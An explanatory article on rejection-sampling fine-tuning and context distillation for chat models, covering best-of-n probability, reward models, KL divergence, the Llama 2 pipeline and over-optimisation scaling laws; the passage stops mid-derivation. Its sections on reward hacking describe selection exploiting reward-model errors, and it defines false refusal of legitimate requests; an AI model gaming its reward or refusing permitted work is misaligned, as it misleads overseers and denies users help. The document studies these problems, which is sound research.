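# Rejection sampling and targeted context distillation as fine-tuning methods for chat models

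## What are these two methods, and what do they start from?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and context distillation both train a chat model on answers that a model wrote. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer has the model write several answers to the same question, scores them with a second model, and trains the chat model on the highest-scoring answer. In context distillation, the developer puts a text in front of the question, such as an instruction to answer safely, and trains the model to give the resulting answer without that text. In targeted context distillation, the developer keeps the answer written with the added text only where a scoring model rates it higher than the answer written without it.

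Deng and colleagues proposed re-ranking a language model's outputs by score in 2019. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, training models to behave as though a long prompt were present. Meta used both methods in one pipeline for the chat versions of Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the targeted form of context distillation.

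### From text predictor to chat model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

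$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Because the program draws at random, the same question can produce a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how widely the answers vary. Without this variation, a scoring model would have nothing to choose between.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gives the right name, then continues with fragments about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives two sentences on George W. Bush and his dates in office, then stops.

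Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first part of that further training. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make those answers more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum includes only the tokens of the answer. The model receives the prompt as input but is not trained to predict what users type. Touvron and colleagues set the loss on prompt tokens to zero for this reason, and Askell and colleagues found that the same restriction significantly improved their imitation-trained models.

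At first, people write the answers used for training. For Llama 2, annotators wrote 27,540 examples. The team stopped there after comparing 180 of the human answers with samples from the fine-tuned model and finding, to its surprise, that the samples were often just as good. Touvron and colleagues then moved their annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. This was a small check by one team on its own model, but it suggests that training on a model's own output might work because good answers are already among the samples, and the harder job is picking them out.

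A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message to change a model's behaviour without training. Every token of the answer depends on this text, so the model samples its answer $y$ to the message $x$ from $p(y \mid c, x)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$, where $c$ is the added text. A safety preprompt is a system prompt meant to make answers safe, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", which Meta used. The effect lasts only while the text is present, and the text takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once. Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt containing 4,600 words of invented conversations, for a window of 8,192 tokens.

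### Human judgements and the reward model

Developers of chat models usually compare answers on helpfulness, which is how well an answer does what the user asked, and harmlessness, which is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, answers concisely and asks for details it lacks. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely refuses to aid a dangerous act, though they add that people and cultures differ over what is harmful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let their paid raters interpret both words largely as they saw fit. Meta's team, which uses the term "safety" where Anthropic uses "harmlessness", gave its annotators written guidelines.

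Helpfulness and safety can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb might be helpful to the person who asked for them, but they are unsafe. The opposite problem is false refusal, which Touvron and colleagues define as refusing a legitimate request because of a safety concern that does not apply. They do not count refusals based on a real limit of the model, such as being unable to join a video call. Adversarial test prompts are written to draw out unsafe answers. Borderline prompts test for false refusal with requests that only look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet.

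Developers mostly collect judgements of these qualities as comparisons. In the Anthropic work, raters chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. Other raters tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta gathered more than a million such comparisons. Such comparisons are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time.

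A reward model turns these comparisons into a score for any answer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. Developers build it from a language model by replacing the output layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single value. They then train it with a ranking loss. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$,

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

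The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_c$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected answers, with the largest adjustments where the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. Askell and colleagues write the loss as $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}})$, which Lambert shows is equal.

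The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 1.5 means little by itself, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable. This doesn't affect either method, because each compares answers to the same prompt.

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models to score helpfulness and safety, because a single model has trouble judging both. On held-out comparisons from Meta's safety data, the safety reward model picked the same answer as the annotator 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy was 94.3% when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but 55.3% when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. A reward model of this kind therefore works fairly well for rejecting bad answers but poorly for ranking good ones.

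One more quantity comes up throughout the subject. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If $P$ assigns probability 0.9 to refusal and 0.1 to compliance, while $Q$ assigns 0.5 to each, then $D_{KL}(P \| Q) = 0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The order of the distributions matters, since $D_{KL}(Q \| P) \approx 0.51$. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far training or selection has moved a model from its starting point, and Askell and colleagues used it as the training loss for context distillation.

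### Both methods on one prompt

One example in the Llama 2 report is a request for a silly guide meant to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. This request can illustrate both methods.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning starts with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the developer draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Suppose $n$ is 4 and the safety reward model does the scoring (the answers and scores here are invented). An answer that provides the guide scores −0.8, a guide that opens with a disclaimer scores 0.3, a curt refusal scores 0.6, and an answer that declines but explains how we know the landings happened scores 1.1. The developer keeps the last answer, pairs it with the original prompt, does the same for many other prompts, and runs supervised fine-tuning on the pairs. If the helpfulness reward model had done the scoring, one of the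 guides might well have won.

In context distillation, the developer puts a safety preprompt before the same request and samples an answer. Meta's example used a general preprompt describing a knowledgeable and empathetic assistant that avoids harmful or unethical content, and the model declined to write the guide and affirmed that the landing was real. The developer then fine-tunes the model on this answer paired with the request alone. In the targeted form, the safety reward model also scores the model's answer without the preprompt, and the developer keeps the preprompted answer for training only if it scores higher. Suppose the preprompt produced the curt refusal, which scores 0.6. The developer would keep it if the answer without the preprompt was the plain guide, at −0.8, but discard it if that answer was the careful explanation, at 1.1.

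The training step is the same supervised fine-tuning in both cases, on pairs of an ordinary prompt $x$ and an improved answer $y^*$. What differs is how the developer obtains $y^*$:

$$\text{rejection sampling:}\quad y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x, y_i), \quad y_1, \dots, y_n \sim p(y \mid x)$$

$$\text{context distillation:}\quad y^* \sim p(y \mid c, x)$$

Each line describes a condition under which the model does better than it does by default. The first gives it many attempts and a judge, and the second gives it a helpful text. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of $y^*$ given $x$ alone, with one attempt and no added text. The practical advantage is that the extra computation happens in advance, during training, instead of each time the model is used. Otherwise, a service that ran best-of-16 sampling for every user would have to generate and score sixteen answers to deliver one, and a service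 that relied on a long preprompt would have to process it in every conversation.

Rejection sampling gets its improvement from the human comparisons used to train the reward model, so it can go wrong wherever the reward model's scores are wrong. Plain context distillation needs no comparisons, only a preprompt of a sentence or two that the model already responds to, but it has no protection against a preprompt that makes an answer worse. The targeted form uses the reward model to guard against this.

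### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Statisticians first used the name "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, which goes back to von Neumann in 1951. It draws samples from a target distribution $q$ that is hard to sample directly by using a proposal distribution $p$ that is easy to sample. The user needs a number $M$ such that $q(y)/p(y)$ never exceeds $M$. The procedure draws $y$ from $p$, accepts it with probability $q(y)/(M\,p(y))$, and otherwise rejects it and draws again. The accepted draws follow $q$ exactly.

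Suppose a model gives answers A and B with equal probability, and the target distribution is 80% A and 20% B. The smallest workable $M$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The procedure accepts every A, and accepts each B with probability 0.2/(1.6 × 0.5) = 0.25. Out of 100 draws, it accepts about 50 As and 12 or 13 Bs, which matches the target ratio of four to one.

The chat-model method draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It has no target distribution and no acceptance probability. If the reward model scores A above B, best-of-4 sampling returns A whenever at least one of the four draws is an A, which happens 94% of the time. The figure rises towards 100% as the number of draws, $n$, grows, and nothing in the procedure holds it at 80%.

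*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers, including the Llama 2 report, use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n rather than the statistical method. It adds that the statistical method has low acceptance rates on high-dimensional data, because the ratio $q/p$ often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Usage also varies within the chat-model literature. Bai and colleagues used the term for a system that drew a set of answers, usually 16, and showed raters the ones a reward model scored highest, without fine-tuning on them. Touvron and colleagues also fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers, which is what "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" refers to.

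## How does picking the best of several answers work, and how far can it be pushed?

Early users of best-of-n sampling applied it at the time of answering. Stiennon and colleagues used it to choose summaries in 2020, and Nakano and colleagues used it in 2021 for WebGPT, which answered questions with the help of a web browser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites both papers as early examples of a simple method that remains a strong baseline. Selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so elementary probability is enough to calculate how much it changes the answers. Whether the answers improve depends on how closely the reward model's scores track real quality.

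### What selection does to the odds

Suppose that a developer draws $n$ answers to one prompt independently, and that no two answers have the same score. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a single answer scores $r$ or lower. The best of the $n$ answers scores $r$ or lower only if all of them do, so

$$P(\text{best} \le r) = F(r)^n$$

A single answer has a 10% chance of ranking in the top 10% of everything the model might write. The best of 4 answers has a $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, chance of ranking there, and the best of 16 has an 81% chance.

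It helps to replace the score with a rank. Let $u = F(r)$, the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. For a single answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has distribution function $u^n$ and therefore density $nu^{n-1}$. This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the original probability of an answer:

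$$p_n(y \mid x) = n\,u^{n-1}\,p(y \mid x)$$

With $n = 4$, the very best answers become four times as likely, the median answer becomes half as likely, and answers at about the 63rd percentile stay as likely as before.

To find how often the selected answer beats a fresh single answer, imagine all $n + 1$ answers together. Each is equally likely to have the top score, so the fresh one wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the selected one with probability

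$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The KL divergence from the original model is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the factor $nu^{n-1}$. That average is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Under the density $nu^{n-1}$, the mean of $\log u$ is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = -\frac{1}{n}$$

which gives

$$D_{KL}(p_n \,\|\, p) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Neither result depends on the prompt, the model or the reward model. The table lists both, with KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The last column assumes that the rewards of single answers are normally distributed.

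| Candidates $n$ | Chance of beating one fresh answer | KL divergence (nats) | Expected gain in reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.83 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

These derivations treat the possible answers as a continuum in which no single answer has noticeable probability. Real answers are strings of tokens, and sometimes one string is much more likely than the rest. For that case, Pukdee and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n sampling returns an answer $y$ as $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that one draw scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

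For the earlier model with two equally likely answers, where best-of-4 sampling returns the better one, A, 94% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.46 nats, not the 0.64 given by the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for any $n$, because selection can at most make A certain, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that several earlier papers had stated the formula as the exact value, and that two recent proofs establish it as an upper bound. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that the gap is small in practice, because a language model has a vast number of possible answers and each has a low probability. That is reasonable for an essay, but less so for a yes-or-no question or a prompt to which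 the model nearly always gives the same refusal.

### Diminishing returns, and why spread matters

The first three extra candidates raise the chance of beating a fresh answer from 50% to 80%. Going from 16 candidates to 64 takes 48 more and adds about four percentage points. The expected reward levels off more slowly, but each fourfold increase in the number of candidates, $n$, adds less than the one before: 1.03 standard deviations, then 0.74, then 0.58. For large $n$ and normally distributed rewards, the gain grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single answer's reward.

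The gain in reward is proportional to $\sigma$, the spread of the candidates' rewards, but the win rate does not depend on it. If 64 candidates differ only in a comma, the reward model still scores the best one above a fresh answer 98.5% of the time, even though no reader would notice the difference.

This holds for any method of favouring high rewards, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show with a short proof. Suppose rewards under the original model are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and some procedure shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of $K$. A standard inequality bounds the gain in average reward, for every positive number $t$, by

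$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-16 sampling, $K = 1.83$, so the bound is 1.92 standard deviations. The table shows that best-of-16 achieves 1.77, so no other rule with the same divergence could do much better. A developer who wants a larger gain has to accept a larger divergence or find a model whose answers vary more in quality.

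Sampling temperature is the obvious way to change how much the candidates differ. Raising it increases the spread but also produces more bad answers, which tends to lower the average quality.

The best temperature therefore depends on $n$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low temperature gives rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a high one gives mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.4. With 4 candidates, the expected best score is 1.03 at the low temperature and 0.94 at the high one. With 16 candidates, the high temperature does better, with 1.97 against 1.77. Touvron and colleagues plotted reward against temperature for Llama 2 to look for the best setting. Aouad and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in all their experiments, so their results don't show which temperature is best.

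### Selecting by rank and re-weighting by reward

Reinforcement learning for chat models usually pursues a different target. It maximises the expected reward minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The exact solution is

$$p_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A small $\lambda$ strongly favours high rewards, and a large $\lambda$ leaves the model almost unchanged. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because computing $Z(x)$ would mean scoring every possible answer.

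Like best-of-n sampling, this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that rises with its reward. The factor in best-of-n sampling depends only on an answer's rank, whereas $e^{r/\lambda}$ depends on the size of the reward. Doubling every score, or widening the gaps between the highest scores, would therefore not change which answers best-of-n sampling returns.

Gui and colleagues found that the distribution with the highest win rate against the original model at a given KL divergence re-weights the model's answers by $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is again the rank and $c$ sets the strength. Best-of-n sampling comes very close to this optimum. The gap is largest at $n = 2$, where the optimal distribution wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 sampling wins 66.7%, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

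The result applies only to wins measured by the same reward that selects the answers, so an answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly counts as a win. It also uses KL divergence to measure unwanted change, but Gui and colleagues found that measured divergence can correspond poorly to changes a person would notice. For example, answer length varied a great deal among models without a matching difference in estimated KL divergence. They see it as an advantage of best-of-n sampling that it never has to estimate the divergence, and so cannot exploit errors in the estimate.

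If the goal is average reward rather than win rate, selecting by rank can be quite inefficient. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Only the rarest answer is much good. Best-of-4 sampling returns the three answers with probabilities of about 32%, 50% and 19%, for an average reward of 0.24 and a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. Exponential re-weighting with the same divergence gives about 47%, 19% and 34%, for an average reward of 0.32. Most of the divergence in best-of-4 sampling comes from promoting the middle answer, which outranks the common one but is barely better.

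As $n$ increases, best-of-n sampling converges on the highest-scoring answer. If that answer has probability $q$, the best of $n$ returns it with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$, which is 92% at $n = 50$ in the three-answer example. Repeating the procedure has the same effect, since taking the best of 4 from a model that already behaves like best-of-4 sampling gives the distribution function $(F^4)^4 = F^{16}$. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that the limit of such repetition is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Converging on one answer is what developers want for some purposes, but in a chat model it may mean that every request for a poem gets the same poem.

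Soft best-of-n sampling avoids the collapse. The developer draws $n$ answers as before, but then picks one at random, choosing answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)/\lambda}}$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, soft best-of-n sampling becomes ordinary best-of-n sampling. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, all candidates become equally likely, so the output follows the original model's distribution. For a fixed $\lambda$ in between, the output distribution approaches the re-weighted distribution $p_\lambda$ as $n$ grows, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds this divergence by $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 16 candidates, the divergence is at most 0.09 nats. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same guarantee would take about 64,000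 candidates. The soft version is therefore most useful for mild selection, where the developer accepts sometimes getting a slightly worse candidate instead of a better one.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

The score is only a prediction of what people would prefer. Among 64 candidates, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be good, but the reward model is also likely to have overrated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, begins when a rising score no longer brings better answers.

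The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and scored them with the gold model. The answers came from GPT-3 models that had already been fine-tuned with supervised learning, mostly one with 1.2 billion parameters.

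In each case, the gold score rose with $n$ at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$ as the distance from the original model, and the original model's average gold score set to zero, the curves fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance the selected answers are no better than unselected ones, and beyond it they are worse.

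With the illustrative, not fitted, values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak falls at $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to $n \approx 148$ candidates.

| Candidates $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | True gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.83 | 90% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 99% |
| 148 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 66% |

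The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. With these coefficients, 16 candidates capture nine tenths of the available gain with about a ninth of the sampling needed to reach the peak. Sampling past the peak also does harm slowly, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. With a worse reward model, which has a larger $\beta$, the peak would occur at far fewer candidates.

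Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, before running an experiment with up to 60,000 candidates. The formula predicted the new results well, so at least in their set-up it holds beyond the data used to propose it.

Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, having started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

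For reinforcement learning, the fitted law has a logarithm in place of the second $d$:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Its peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold very near the starting point. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and also for the same deterioration, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the curves were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning law to methods that train a model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements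 as a stand-in for true quality, the law had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

### Why quality turns down

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the milder version, the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Picking the highest-scoring answer then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal and both distributions are normal, half of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality. True quality therefore improves less than the score does, but it still goes up whenever the score goes up.

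A decline in answer quality has a different cause. Stricter selection picks answers less like those on which the reward model was trained, and patterns from the training data may no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would learn to favour length, and strict selection would then pick answers that are far too long. A safety score could fail in a similar way by favouring refusals. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to this effect, which fits their finding that larger and presumably more robust reward models have a smaller $\beta$.

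The experiment used a gold model in place of human labelers, so its results include errors the proxy makes in predicting the labels. They don't include errors in the labels themselves, which can arise because a rater may prefer an answer that only looks correct. The proxy and gold models also had the same architecture, so their errors may be correlated in ways that a reward model's errors and a person's are not. The results are therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the value of $n$ at which a real system peaks.

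### How much selection a reward model can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, the largest achievable gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL divergence of $K$ grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

up to constants. When $K$ is small, the amount of selection limits the gain. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, the reward model has no more information to offer, and further selection risks over-optimisation. Since $K$ is about $\log n - 1$ for best-of-n sampling, the number of candidates worth drawing can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rewards for collecting more data are modest, too. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

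Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The square root of $\log M$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variance in peak gains when the labels were free of noise. A plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the data could not show which fitted better. The experiment does rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root.

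The researchers used 300 comparisons for every prompt and increased the total number of comparisons, $M$, by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. They also say that tests with human preferences remain to be done.

Mathematics problems need no gold model, because an answer is either right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answer questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and used an off-the-shelf reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by $n = 512$. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The downturn is evidently not an artefact of synthetic labels, and with a weak reward model it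 can appear within a few hundred candidates.

They address this by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the developer subtracts a multiple of its error from the score before choosing an answer. This raised peak accuracy on GSM8K to 82.6%, and accuracy with 512 candidates was 81.1%. The method adds about as much computation as running the reward model once more per answer.

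The results on other tasks are harder to interpret. With 512 candidates on BIG-Bench Hard, combining the reward model and the penalty scored 11.0%, while using the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer, scored 22.1%. The penalty alone also beat the combination on a set of harder mathematics problems, but by less. This is probably due as much to the reward model being poor at those tasks as to any merit in the penalty, and a developer with a better reward model might gain less from the penalty.

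Khalaf and colleagues prefer to stop at the $n$ where true quality peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. They also apply it to soft best-of-n sampling and to a variant called Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of candidates is random. When the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the exponentially re-weighted distribution. The main practical obstacle is the need for true scores, since reward models exist largely because true scores are expensive. But a few hundred human ratings may be affordable if they are only needed to choose one number.

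HedgeTune rests on a theorem that true quality, as $n$ grows, either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose that answers between the 30th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score are good, as are those in the top 5%, and all others are worthless. The chance that best-of-n sampling returns a good answer is

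$$0.6^n - 0.3^n + 1 - 0.95^n$$

This rises from 35% at $n = 1$ to 37% at $n = 2$, falls to 30% at $n = 5$, and then climbs to 56% at $n = 16$. The curve changes direction only once if true quality first rises and then falls as the score increases. That may well be the usual case, and it matches the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but a developer who sees quality dip at a small $n$ can't be sure it will keep falling.

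Developers can also replace the reward model before selection makes its scores unreliable. Gao and colleagues analysed this for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, their law predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The new comparisons help because they cover the kind of answer the current model writes, on which the old reward model had become unreliable. They do not reduce random noise in the scores, which lowers the gain in every round.

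## How is a chat model trained on its own best answers?

Lambert calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning one of the most widely used and least documented methods of training on preferences. The basic loop is short, but the results depend on choices that published accounts often leave out, including how many answers to sample and which version of the model to fine-tune.

### The training loop

The developer needs prompts and a reward model. The simplest option is reusing the prompts from the earlier supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers produces the next model. Lambert lists sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 as common and says successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

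The developer can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers in the whole pool. Lambert compares the two rules on five prompts with four answers each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Best per prompt | Best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
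| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Pooling compares scores across prompts, but the ranking loss doesn't guarantee that those scores are comparable. In practice they may be comparable enough. Meta had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and Touvron and colleagues found that the Llama 2 reward models' scores agreed well with the ratings. But pooling also drops prompt 5, where the model did worst and might have had the most to learn.

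A minimum score has the same drawback. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws 16 answers to each prompt, keeps the top one only if its score passes a threshold, fine-tunes for two passes through the data, and repeats the process with the updated model. The threshold keeps bad answers out of the training data, but it also removes the prompts that the model can't yet answer well.

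Fine-tuning on the winners pulls the model towards $p_n$, the distribution of best-of-n answers. Averaged over many winners, the loss for a prompt is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_n}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = D_{KL}(p_n \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(p_n)$$

The last term, the entropy of $p_n$, does not depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so the loss is lowest when $p_\theta = p_n$. A model with this distribution would write best-of-n answers in a single attempt.

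Repeating the process can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The best of 4 answers from a best-of-4 model is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original. If each round trains the model to match its best-of-$n$ output perfectly and the reward model doesn't change, $k$ rounds are equivalent to best-of-$n^k$ but take only $kn$ draws per prompt. Three rounds of best-of-4 would therefore match best-of-64 with 12 draws. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that sampling from the updated model in each round was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting model.

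Actual training falls short of this ideal because the developer usually has one winning answer per prompt, and the model has to generalise from those to prompts it has not seen. Over-optimisation also compounds across rounds. Three perfect rounds of best-of-4 with the same reward model would exploit its errors as much as best-of-64 does, so there is good reason to retrain the reward model between rounds.

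A model may also improve from further fine-tuning on its own text, whichever answers the developer picks. Lambert's companion code checks for this on the GSM8K math problems by training one model on the top-scoring answers and another on randomly chosen ones. If the first model does no better than the second, using the reward model to select answers didn't help.

### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

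Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches for the Llama 2 reward models. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets together have about 166,000. Meta's conversations were also longer, averaging 3.9 turns.

The reward models started from checkpoints (saved versions) of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues wanted the judge and the chat model to have the same knowledge, because a judge that knew less might favour invented facts. They also changed the ranking loss to use the annotators' four-level ratings:

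$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

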